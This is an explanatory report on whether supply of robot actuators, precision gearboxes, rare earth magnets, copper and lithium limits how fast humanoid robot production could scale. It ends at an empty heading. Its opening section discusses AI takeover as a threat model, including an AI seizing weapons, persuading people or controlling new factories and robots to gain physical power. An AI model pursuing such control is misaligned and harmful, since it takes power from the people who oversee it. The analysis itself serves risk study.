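# Do actuator and materials supply chains limit how much physical power advanced AI can gain?

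## What robots are made of and why supply could matter for AI risk

Anyone with enough computers can copy an artificial intelligence (AI) system in seconds, but to make a robot, people or other machines have to mine and refine metals, wind motors, cut gears and assemble the parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. The question is how long this would take, and whether a shortage of motors, gears, magnets or metals could prevent it altogether.

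Physical power is the amount of physical work, building and force that a system can direct. No single number measures it, because a thousand warehouse robots, a thousand bulldozers and a thousand armed drones give whoever controls them quite different abilities. An AI system that pays or persuades people to work for it has some physical power without any robots, but it loses that power if they refuse, whereas robots would let it act without their agreement.

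### Two scenarios

In the more ordinary scenario, companies and governments automate physical work very quickly because AI has become good enough to run robots in warehouses, on building sites and in armies. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could reinforce itself once automated factories build more automated factories. They argue that if this happened fast, a country leading in AI and robotics could soon hold a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. Slow supply chains would give other countries, and the workers robots replace, more time to react.

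The other scenario is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against people's will. Davidson and Hadshar link this to industry too, writing that "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure." In their view, a faster build-up of robots and factories means that AI could overthrow humanity sooner, though they call the note rough and say they are not very confident in its conclusions. An AI system that could seize existing weapons or win over enough people would not have to wait for new robots and factories, but it would still depend on human labour until it had the machines to maintain itself.

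The two scenarios probably require very different numbers of robots. Billions of people do physical work, and replacing most of them would take an enormous number of robots, while a takeover might need far fewer. A parts shortage that held back automation for a decade could therefore have little effect on a takeover, and an estimate of how many robots the world can build is of little use without specifying what the robots are for.

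### Inside a robot joint

An actuator is a device that turns energy into motion. Some actuators run on compressed air or pressurised oil, but nearly all of those in a modern humanoid (a roughly human-shaped robot built to work in places made for people) are electric motors with gears attached. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Each robot therefore needs 78 of any part that appears once in every actuator.

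The fixed part of a motor, the stator, is a ring of steel teeth wound with copper wire. The moving part, the rotor, carries a ring of permanent magnets. Current through the coils creates a magnetic field, the electronics shift that field around the ring, and the magnets follow it. These motors are small. In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) searched for the best design of a leg actuator that had to fit, with its gearbox, into a cylinder 98 millimetres across and 50 millimetres long, slightly bigger than a tin of tuna. The magnets in their candidate designs were between one and three millimetres thick.

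Such a motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, and legs need a lot of it. Huang and colleagues simulated a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, and found that torque at its knees and hips peaked at 103 newton metres in fast walking and 139 in jumping. Holding up 14 kilograms at the end of a one-metre bar takes about as much torque as the jump. The motor therefore drives the joint through a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. With a gear ratio of N to 1, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets N times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

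*X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid with wheels on its legs, whose actuators show how gearing trades speed for torque. One has a gear ratio of 36 to 1 and gives up to 20 newton metres at a top speed of 130 turns a minute. Another has a ratio of 72 to 1 and gives twice the torque at half the speed, but weighs 50 grams more. The robot's largest actuator weighs 990 grams and reaches 120 newton metres through a 16-to-1 gearbox, so its motor has to supply only about 7.5 newton metres.

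Denain and Rivière distinguish the main types of reducer by where they go in the body:

- Planetary gearboxes suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. A central gear drives several smaller ones that roll around inside a toothed ring.
- Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. An off-centre shaft wobbles a lobed disc inside a ring of pins, and the disc creeps round by a small step with every turn.
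- Strain wave gears fit cramped places such as wrists and fingers. An oval plug bends a thin, toothed steel cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the plug must turn 100 times for the cup to turn once.

Some robots' legs and arms use actuators that push in a straight line, like a piston, and these have a roller screw instead of a reducer. Threaded rollers between a screw shaft and a nut convert the motor's rotation into a strong, slow push.

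Among the remaining parts, bearings carry the load and keep the gears in line. A position sensor, or encoder, measures the angle of the shaft so that the drive electronics can switch current to the right coils at the right moment. *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (2025) presents a robot whose drive electronics sit directly behind each motor, accept up to 100 volts and adjust the current 20,000 times a second. Many joints also contain a torque sensor, but a good design can do without one, so the parts list for one robot is a poor guide to what every robot must have. In *AthenaZero*, Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs and calculates the force at each joint from the current in the motor.

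High gear ratios have a drawback that bears directly on supply, because avoiding it requires a larger motor. Morgan and colleagues explain that a ratio of N to 1 multiplies the rotor's inertia, its resistance to being sped up or slowed down, by N squared. The factor is 100 at 10 to 1 and 6,400 at 80 to 1, a common ratio in commercial robot arms. They calculate that this effect more than doubles the mass that a person or object "feels" on contact with a highly geared arm. Low gearing avoids the problem but makes holding still harder. Their low-geared robot can hold a load for minutes, while a highly geared arm could hold it indefinitely.

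A designer can get the same torque from a small motor with a lot of gearing or a big motor with little. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observed in September 2026 that Western humanoids tend to use high-ratio strain wave gears, while Chinese ones tend to use big motors and minimal gearing, since Chinese firms can buy magnets cheaply and save on expensive reducers. People worry most about shortages of magnets and precision gears, but a firm that runs short of one can partly make up for it by redesigning its robots to use more of the other. The redesigned robots would be somewhat heavier or less agile.

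### What the magnets do

A permanent magnet produces its field without using current or giving off heat. The stronger the magnet, the less of it a motor needs. Most compact, powerful motors use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron (NdFeB), which hold so much magnetic energy for their volume that, as *Searching the weakest link* (2018) notes, they can be small and still give a large enough field. In a robot arm, a lighter motor at the wrist also allows lighter motors at the elbow and shoulder, which have to lift it.

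Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that occur together in ore. Four of them matter for magnets, where they serve two purposes.

Neodymium and praseodymium, light rare earths often sold together as NdPr, make up more than a quarter of the weight of most NdFeB magnets. Iron provides most of the magnetism. The light rare earths add to it and, more importantly, fix its direction along one axis of the crystal. Without them, the material would be easy to magnetise and demagnetise.

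The heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium are added to NdFeB magnets to help them withstand heat. A magnet's resistance to demagnetisation, called its coercivity, falls quickly in NdFeB as the temperature rises. *Effect of Al-Zn alloy wafer grain boundary diffusion on the magnetism* (Liu, Fang and Perlin, 2026) reports a drop of 5 to 6 percent for every 10 °C. At that rate, a magnet that warms from 20 to 120 °C loses roughly half its coercivity. This is a problem in a motor, because working hard heats the coils and also exposes the magnets to a strong opposing field. Dysprosium and terbium atoms replace some of the neodymium and hold the direction of magnetisation more firmly, but they also make the magnet weaker because their own magnetism points against that of the iron.

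Alden cites a US Department of Energy table that shows the trade-off between heat tolerance and strength. A kilogram of magnet rated to 120 °C contains 272 grams of light rare earths and 28 grams of dysprosium, while a kilogram rated to 150 °C contains 258 and 42 grams. The total is 300 grams in both grades, so each added gram of dysprosium replaces a gram of the metals that make the magnet strong. Terbium is about 2.5 times as effective as dysprosium per gram, so analysts often combine the two as "dysprosium-equivalent", counting each gram of terbium as 2.5 grams of dysprosium.

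Manufacturers can also put the heavy metals only where they help. Demagnetisation starts at the surfaces of the tiny grains that make up the magnet. In grain boundary diffusion, the maker coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it, so that the atoms spread inwards along the boundaries between grains and form a protective shell around each one. Liu and colleagues report that the atoms usually reach a depth of between a few hundred micrometres and a few millimetres. This is a problem for thick magnets, but it should be a much smaller one for magnets as thin as those in the leg actuator of Huang and colleagues.

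How much heavy rare earth a robot needs depends on how hot its joints run. Robot makers do not publish the magnet grades they use, so Alden has to infer them from the temperature limits of motors sold for robot joints.

### Stocks, doublings and delays

The number of robots in existence (the stock) depends on how many are built each year (the flow) and how long they last. If factories build 10,000 robots a year and each lasts five years, the stock levels off at 50,000. An embargo on magnets stops production of new robots, but existing ones keep working until they wear out. A company that wants to automate an industry needs a supply of new robots for years, whereas an AI system that tried to seize machines would rely first on those already built.

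Steady percentage growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time. Suppose a factory system makes 10,000 robots a year and doubles its yearly output every year. After *n* doublings it makes 10,000 × 2ⁿ robots a year, which is 320,000 after five years and 10.24 million after ten. Reaching 10.24 million would take five years if output doubled every six months, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. The starting point matters much less, since starting with twice the output would save only one doubling.

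Denain and Rivière measure the doubling of yearly robot output, while Davidson and Hadshar measure the doubling of the total number of robots in the world. In steady exponential growth, the two soon grow at the same rate. When output is flat, the total still grows for a while, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Growth of this kind eventually runs into the supply of some part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world makes 30 million gearboxes a year and each robot needs 30. Gearbox supply then caps production at one million robots a year, even if no gearboxes go to other uses. If robot output starts at 10,000 a year and doubles yearly, it reaches that cap during the seventh year. If gearbox output meanwhile doubles every two years, robot output doesn't reach the rising cap for a little over 13 years, at about 100 million robots a year. Robot output then keeps growing, but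 only as fast as gearbox output.

Much of the disagreement over supply chains is about whether a given shortage is a delay of this sort or a permanent limit. A factory that takes a year to build is plainly a delay. Rare earths also look more like a delay than a limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, describes them as relatively plentiful in the earth's crust. However, rich deposits are uncommon, and the metals are so chemically alike that they are hard to separate, so new supply is slow to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than raw materials, to set the final limit on how many robots the planet could support. That may well be right about the distant future, but it has little bearing on the first ten years. For governments writing rules or researchers working on AI safety, a ten-year delay could be nearly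 as useful as a permanent limit.

A shortage can also affect one country without affecting the world as a whole. In 2025, carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find magnets because Chinese export controls required a licence, not because ore was scarce. Alden warns that tighter controls could concentrate robot production in China, even at volumes that global supply could easily support. A worldwide shortage of dysprosium would slow every robot maker, whereas an embargo slows only some and gives the others an advantage.

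## Mineral market data: how many robots today's rare earth supply could support

In 2024 the world produced enough of the four magnet rare earths for about 80 million humanoid robots, if nobody had used the metals for anything else. This figure is world supply divided by Alden's estimate of the amount in one robot, and both numbers are uncertain. Robot makers plan to build far fewer than 80 million robots this decade, but rapidly automating physical work might require far more.

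### From ore to magnet

Most rare earths come from two hard minerals, bastnaesite and monazite, or from soft clays. The hard minerals hold mainly light rare earths. Dysprosium and terbium come mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where weathered granite has left rare earth ions loosely attached to the clay particles.

At a hard-rock mine, machines crush and grind the ore, then separate out the rare earth minerals using froth, gravity or magnets. According to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, processors then break these minerals down chemically, dissolve the rare earths in acid, remove impurities and precipitate a mixed powder. Clay needs no crushing, and miners often leach it in place by running a solution through the ground to carry out the rare earth ions. This is cheap, but it can contaminate soil and groundwater.

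Separation comes next and is technically the hardest step. In the usual method, solvent extraction, the plant dissolves the powder and stirs the solution with an organic liquid that does not mix with water. Some elements pass into the organic liquid slightly more readily than others, so when the two liquids settle apart, each holds a slightly different mixture. The plant repeats this in tank after tank. If each stage made the organic liquid 1.5 times richer in one element relative to its neighbour, ten stages would turn an equal mixture into one about 98 percent pure. Buyers typically want at least 99.5 percent, and the plant has to separate many elements. Separation can involve hundreds of chemical stages, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. Plants usually leave neodymium and praseodymium together, since magnet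 makers can use one in place of the other.

Separation produces oxides, which a refinery typically turns into metal by passing an electric current through molten salt that contains them. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into flakes and mills them into a fine powder. A press squeezes the powder into blocks while a magnetic field lines up the grains. A furnace then sinters the blocks, fusing the grains without fully melting them. Finally, the maker cuts, coats and magnetises the pieces.

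China's share rises at each stage from mining to magnet making. In 2024, according to the IEA, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of sintered magnets. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's refining share at 85 percent for 2025 and projects 70 percent by 2035 if new plants elsewhere open on schedule.

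Heavy rare earths are different because China depends on Myanmar for much of the ore. Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024. Sanderson reports that a rebel army seized the main mining area that October and put a 20 percent levy on exports. Shipments to China in March 2025 were 89 percent lower than a year earlier but recovered within weeks.

*Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), an annual summary from the US Geological Survey, has the newest figures for all rare earths together. Mines worldwide produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides in 2025, up from 380,000 the year before. China produced 270,000 tonnes, the United States 51,000, Australia 29,000 and Myanmar 22,000. A tonne of oxide contains about 0.86 tonnes of metal. The Chinese figure is uncertain because it is a government production quota and leaves out undocumented mining. China did not publish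 its quota for 2025, as Sanderson notes, so the 270,000 tonnes appears to be the 2024 quota carried forward.

### What one robot contains

Alden starts from published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnet per humanoid. The low end applies to robots with high gear ratios and the high end to those with big motors and little gearing. *2025 NdFeB Market* (2025), from the price agency Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), gives a similar 2 to 4 kilograms for Tesla's Optimus, and Argus Media cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms. Their agreement is weak evidence, since analysts may be repeating one another.

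Alden assumes an even split between the magnet grades rated to 120 and 150 °C, which contain 35 grams of dysprosium per kilogram on average. Alden halves this amount, because grain boundary diffusion often cuts dysprosium use by 50 percent or more, and replaces the dysprosium removed with NdPr. Each kilogram of magnet then contains 17.5 grams of dysprosium and 282.5 grams of NdPr. A robot with 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet would therefore need 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of NdPr. Livewire Markets' *Rise of the machines* gives Morgan Stanley's figure as 0.9 kilograms of NdPr, near the middle of Alden's range.

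Alden takes supply figures from IEA data for 2024. The world sold about 87,000 tonnes (87 million kilograms) of NdPr, 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium. If each tonne of terbium counts as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium, the two heavy metals total 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent.

At the midpoint of 3.25 kilograms of magnet per robot, ten million robots a year would need about 9,200 tonnes of NdPr (roughly 10 percent of world supply) and 570 tonnes of dysprosium (12 percent). One billion robots a year would need between 10 and 11 times the 2024 supply of NdPr and 12 times that of dysprosium-equivalent.

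The same numbers also give a production ceiling for each metal, which is the number of robots its entire current output could supply each year. The table shows how these ceilings change when one of Alden's assumptions varies and the others stay at their midpoints.

| Assumption | Dysprosium per robot | Ceiling from heavy rare earths | Ceiling from NdPr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alden's midpoint (3.25 kg of magnet) | 57 g | 83 million | 95 million |
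| 2 kg of magnet | 35 g | 134 million | 154 million |
| 4.5 kg of magnet | 79 g | 60 million | 68 million |
| Magnets one heat grade higher | 85 g | 55 million | 98 million |
| Magnets one heat grade lower | 28 g | 165 million | 92 million |
| No saving from grain boundary diffusion | 114 g | 41 million | 101 million |

The magnet's weight affects the estimates for both metals. The other two assumptions greatly affect the dysprosium estimate but hardly change the one for NdPr. Alden estimates that a single step in heat grade changes heavy rare earth use by up to 50 percent, and the grade used here is only an inference. In the worst case for all three assumptions, a robot needs 236 grams of dysprosium, and supply could support only 20 million robots. With light magnets of a lower heat grade, NdPr runs out first, at about 150 million robots.

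The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 150 million robots a year. That range is wide, but it is well above a million and well below a billion. Alden counts only the metal in finished magnets and leaves out what magnet makers lose when they cut the blocks, though they recycle much of that scrap.

Electric cars already use these magnets in bulk. Alden calculates that the average electric car sold in 2025, including plug-in hybrids, contains 1.4 kilograms of NdFeB magnet, less than half as much as a humanoid. But car motors run hotter, so their magnets need about 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram, and one car uses the same amount of heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots. The 21 million electric cars sold that year used about 31 percent of the world's dysprosium-equivalent, enough for 26 million robots.

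The IEA gives a higher figure, 2 to 4 kilograms of magnet per car motor, but its totals fit Alden's average better. It attributes 9 percent of magnet rare earth demand in 2024 to electric cars. Just over 17 million were sold that year, so this comes to about 1.6 kilograms of magnet per car. Many electric cars have motors without rare earth magnets, which lowers the average.

Robot makers that cannot buy from China could build far fewer robots. Alden calculates that Lynas of Australia and MP Materials of the United States, the two largest producers outside China, refine about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 8.7 million robots. The total for all non-Chinese producers may be higher. If China's share of refining fell to 85 percent in 2025, the rest of the world must have refined roughly 13,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16,000 tonnes of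 NdPr, so refining limits supply more than mining does.

Magnet-making is an even tighter limit. SMM puts China's output of NdFeB blanks, the blocks that magnets are cut from, at about 330,000 tonnes in 2025. If that is 94 percent of the world total, the rest of the world makes only about 21,000 tonnes, enough for six or seven million robots. The IEA expects existing and announced magnet projects outside China to have capacity for about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. That would be enough for some 18 million robots, but only if none went to cars or other products.

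Hardly any heavy rare earths are refined outside China. In *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), Johnston reports that several American companies produced small amounts in 2025, but none did so steadily at commercial scale. The US government has lent MP Materials $150 million for a separation plant, and an Australian producer plans another in Malaysia.

### How many robots people expect

Forecasts for the next decade mostly stay under the worldwide ceiling. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) puts current shipments below 100,000 a year and forecasts a little over 700,000 in 2035. Goldman Sachs (2024) forecast 1.4 million for the same year, four times its estimate from a year earlier, which suggests how uncertain such forecasts are. Alden cites a Bank of America projection of 10 million a year by 2035.

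The same bank expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). At that rate, yearly output would double about every 13 months. If that pace continued, robots would need all of today's heavy rare earth supply by about 2037.

Longer-range forecasts usually give the number of robots in use rather than the number built each year. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) reports that the bank expects 13 million humanoids in use by 2035 and a billion by 2050. Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, and Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion by 2040. If a robot lasts ten years, replacing worn-out robots in fleets of one, three and ten billion would take 100 million, 300 million and one billion new robots a year. All three rates are above the midpoint ceiling,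 though by then old robots would also be a source of magnets. InvestMETS's *Robots join critical minerals queue* quotes Morgan Stanley's estimate that by 2050 humanoids will add NdPr demand equal to 167 percent of total world use in 2030.

Some warnings about shortages mix up robots in use with robots built per year. Ryan Castilloux, head of the research firm Adamas Intelligence, told S&P Global (2026) that Musk's 10 billion robots would "necessitate more than 100 times current global production" of NdFeB magnets. At 3.25 kilograms each, 10 billion robots contain 32.5 million tonnes of magnet. World output is about 350,000 tonnes a year, based on SMM's figure for China, so the robots would need 93 times annual output, or 114 times at 4 kilograms each. Castilloux's figure therefore roughly matches the magnets in the entire robot population divided by a single year's production.

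If manufacturers built Musk's target of 10 billion robots evenly over ten years, the robots would need about nine times present magnet output each year. In practice, production would start small, so the figure would be higher in the final years. If production doubled every year, manufacturers would build about half of the robots in the last year, which would take about 46 times present output.

The banks estimate how many robots people will buy as the technology gradually improves. If an AI could suddenly do most physical work, demand would be much larger, and the billion-a-year figure would be more informative than any of the banks' forecasts.

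### The balance problem

Expanding supply tenfold is harder for rare earths than for most metals because they are mined together, in proportions set by the ore. In the average compositions Sanderson gives, cerium and lanthanum, which are cheap and have few uses in magnets, make up 63 percent of the rare earths in monazite and 82 percent in bastnaesite. Dysprosium makes up 0.6 percent in monazite and 0.03 percent in bastnaesite. A mine that produced enough NdPr for 100 robots would yield enough dysprosium and terbium for about seven if the ore were bastnaesite, or 57 if it were monazite.

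The price of dysprosium therefore has little influence on how much of it most mines produce. At Johnston's average prices for 2025, the separated oxides from a kilogram of average bastnaesite rare earths would sell for about $13. Dysprosium would bring in seven cents of that, so doubling its price would give a mining company almost no reason to dig more. If the company expanded anyway, it would have to find buyers for more cerium and lanthanum, which sell for $1 to $2 a kilogram. The industry calls this the balance problem, or the basket problem.

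A rich, fully automated economy could mine enough ore to meet its dysprosium needs and stockpile or throw away whatever it didn't need. On an optimistic estimate, it would have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium. The world today mines slightly more than that, roughly 120 tonnes for every tonne of dysprosium sold. Monazite alone would require about 170 tonnes and bastnaesite more than 3,000, so the estimate depends on clays, which are richer in heavy rare earths. The IEA is unsure how far clay mining can expand.

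Even so, the ore would be cheap compared with the robot. US mines produced concentrate worth $240 million in 2025, or about $4.70 per kilogram of rare earth oxide it contained. At 100 grams of oxide per gram of dysprosium, the 57 grams of dysprosium in a robot would require about $30 worth of concentrate. With bastnaesite, the cost would be around $1,000, still a small part of the $35,000 that Bank of America estimates for the parts of a Chinese humanoid. Separation would add to both costs.

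Volume is a bigger obstacle than cost. At 100 to 1, a billion robots a year would need about 6.6 million tonnes of rare earth oxides, 17 times what the world mined in 2025. Known reserves of somewhat more than 85 million tonnes would last about 13 years at that rate, but reserves include only deposits worth mining at present prices, so they would grow if prices rose. The waste would also be hazardous, since many rare earth ores contain radioactive thorium and uranium.

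### Copper and lithium

Humanoids also need copper for wiring and motor coils, and lithium for batteries. Morgan Stanley's podcast *Thoughts on the Market* estimates that each robot needs about 6.5 kilograms of copper and 2 kilograms of lithium. Building a billion robots a year would use 6.5 million tonnes of copper, a little over a quarter of what mines now produce annually, while building ten million would use 0.3 percent.

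Copper could still be a problem, because other buyers already want more than mines are likely to supply. The IEA expects supply in 2035 to fall 25 percent short of demand. S&P Global's figures for how much copper robots would need are hard to reconcile. Castilloux's estimate is that 10 billion robots could take four times the world's yearly copper output, which works out to about 9 kilograms each. A study by S&P Global gives 16.5 million tonnes for the same number of robots, or less than 2 kilograms each. That total may cover only one year's demand.

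Morgan Stanley's figure of 2 kilograms of lithium probably refers to lithium carbonate, the compound that battery makers buy, which is less than a fifth lithium by weight. A humanoid's battery is much smaller than a car's. The bank expects humanoids to add about 20 percent to 2030 demand for lithium and 5 percent for copper, far less than the 167 percent it expects for NdPr. The IEA expects lithium demand to more than triple by 2040 under current policies, mainly because of cars and energy storage.

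### Supply at today's prices

All these ceilings are based on what mines and factories produced for existing buyers at the prices they paid. Robot makers could pay much more. Chris Berry, a metals consultant, told S&P Global in February 2026 that NdPr oxide was trading at over $120,000 per kilogram. The unit must be a tonne, because Johnston's average for 2025 is $69 per kilogram. At $120 per kilogram, the NdPr in a humanoid costs about $130. If the price rose tenfold, the robot would cost roughly $1,200 more, about 3 percent of Bank of America's figure for the cost of its parts.

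Robot makers could therefore outbid many other users and get magnets quickly, but the supply of metal would not grow until new mines and refineries opened, which takes years. Until then, the makers of fridges, loudspeakers and perhaps cars would have to use less of the metal or switch to other kinds of motor.

Existing plants could also make more than they do now. SMM reports that Chinese magnet factories ran at 67 percent of capacity in December 2025. If that month's figures are typical, the factories could have made about 180,000 more tonnes of magnet material over the year at full capacity, enough for some 55 million robots. But they would have needed the metal to make it, and the Chinese government limits how much its companies may mine and refine. Sanderson argues that Beijing uses these quotas to manage prices, so low output does not necessarily mean producers are at their limit.

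A similar calculation in 2015 would have been too pessimistic about electric cars. The 21 million sold in 2025 would have needed about a fifth of the world's 2015 demand for magnet rare earths. Supply has grown and demand has roughly doubled since then, so those cars now account for about a tenth. Doubling every ten years would still be much too slow for a billion robots a year, because supply would take about 35 years to grow the necessary ten- to twelvefold. But the IEA finds that supply grew faster than demand over the past decade, so producers had little reason to expand faster.

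## Counts of parts and factories: what would run out first

Rare earth supply could support tens of millions of humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that the world currently makes enough precision gearboxes for only about 500,000 a year, even if no other machine used them. Gearbox factories are easier to expand than mines, though, so this limit could rise faster than the one set by rare earths.

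### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
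| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Quadrupeds mainly do inspection, security and surveillance work, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid output will keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million a year in 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, likewise concluded that institutions and companies bought most of 2025's humanoids to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). Denain and Rivière consider the ten-month doubling time for quadrupeds a more reliable guide, but they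 still give the humanoid trend some weight because manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines.

So far the trend has held. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent on a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives competing counts. Counterpoint Research found just over 22,000, up almost 300 percent, and Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. At the growth rates from IDC and Counterpoint, shipments double every five or six months.

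The highest claim, reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), comes from another Chinese industry group. Such a high first-half total looks doubtful, because the forecasts for the whole of 2026 listed that July in *Orders booked to 2027* (TMTPost, 2026) ranged from 40,000 to 62,500.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid. The IFR's figure of 7,000 for 2025, less than half of Denain and Rivière's, covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). According to Yang's *Counterpoint: Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300 percent* (2026), Unitree shipped over 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, most of them its small G1, and AgiBot shipped about 9,700. UBTech shipped about 1,000, but it has raised its 2026 target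 for its industrial model to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000. Over 60 percent of all the humanoids went into entertainment, education, research and data collection. Factories took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots in six months.

Industrial arms are a much bigger business. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which forecasts 806,000 for 2029.

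Announced capacity for humanoids is far larger than output. Tesla projects a million a year, though Argus Media notes that it gave no date. *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) reports that Tesla did not say how many robots it had built on its July 2026 earnings call, and that it was still installing its first production lines. The American start-up Figure has delivered over 350 of its latest model and in under four months raised production from one a day to one an hour, or almost 9,000 a year if the line ran day and night. *Humanoid Robotics*, from the investment newsletter calypsoresearch, lists a Figure target of 100,000 within four years and a plant for 30,000 a year planned by Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Agility Robotics designed its Oregon factory, RoboFab, to reach more than 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes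 150 to 500.

### Dividing parts by robots

To find which part would run out first, Denain and Rivière estimated the world's yearly output of each part and divided it by the number in one robot. Factories make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in their parts list uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots a year. Factories also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which at four per robot is also enough for 500,000. Output of strain wave gears is about 12 million a year, enough for a million robots with twelve each. The ceilings for the scarcer parts are as follows.

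| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

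Denain and Rivière think their output figures for the parts below the reducers are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little. Most other parts are plentiful. Each year the world makes 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings, and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, so those batteries would be enough for about a billion robots.

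Production would have to double five times to go from 16,000 humanoids a year to 500,000, which would use all of today's planetary and cycloidal reducers. It would reach that level about two and a half years after 2025 if it doubled every six months, and in a little under four years if it doubled every nine. Robot makers would feel the shortage earlier, because other machines need reducers too. An industrial arm with six joints typically has a reducer in each, so 600,000 arms a year could use up to 3.6 million of the 17 million reducers in the count.

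The ceilings also depend on the robot's design. If engineers could use any type of reducer in any joint, 17 million reducers would be enough for about 770,000 robots with 22 each, so swapping types would raise the ceiling by only half. But some robots need different parts. According to calypsoresearch, Tesla's Optimus has 14 strain wave gears and 14 planetary roller screws, one for each of the 28 actuators in its body. A shortage of cycloidal reducers would not affect it. But a million of these robots would need 14 million strain wave gears, more than the world makes, so Tesla cannot reach its own target until its suppliers expand greatly.

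Many other designs use strain wave gears only in the upper body. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) shows arms with strain wave gears at ratios of 50 to 1 or more, and legs with motors geared at only 5 to 1 or 10 to 1. Low gearing also makes some torque sensors unnecessary.

Hands could change the count much more. The parts list Denain and Rivière used describes a fairly cheap humanoid with simple hands. They estimate that Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators per hand, whereas McKinsey counts 50 for both hands. Even on McKinsey's lower count, an Optimus has 78 actuators, three and a half times as many as the 22 reducers in the parts list. The additional gears are tiny, so they would not necessarily draw on the same supply of reducers as knees and shoulders. They would need their own production lines, and Denain and Rivière warn that existing suppliers may not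 have enough capacity for them.

However, robots may not need such hands to be useful. Warehouse work and light manufacturing often require much less dexterity, and Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done very precise work with simple grippers. A shortage of finger actuators would delay robots that could do nearly everything a person can, but manufacturers could still build millions of less capable ones.

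All these numbers are rough. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot parts, because there is no standard parts list and the supply data are poor. For strain wave gears, the newsletter calypsoresearch expects robot makers in 2028 to need about three times the world's present capacity. Its forecasts for individual makers add up to roughly 8 million gears, which implies a present capacity of two to three million a year, about a fifth of Denain and Rivière's figure for output. At that capacity, the ceiling would be around 200,000 robots. The newsletter is a weak source, but a disagreement this large suggests that the true ceiling for reducers could be half or twice the headline figure.

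### Making motors

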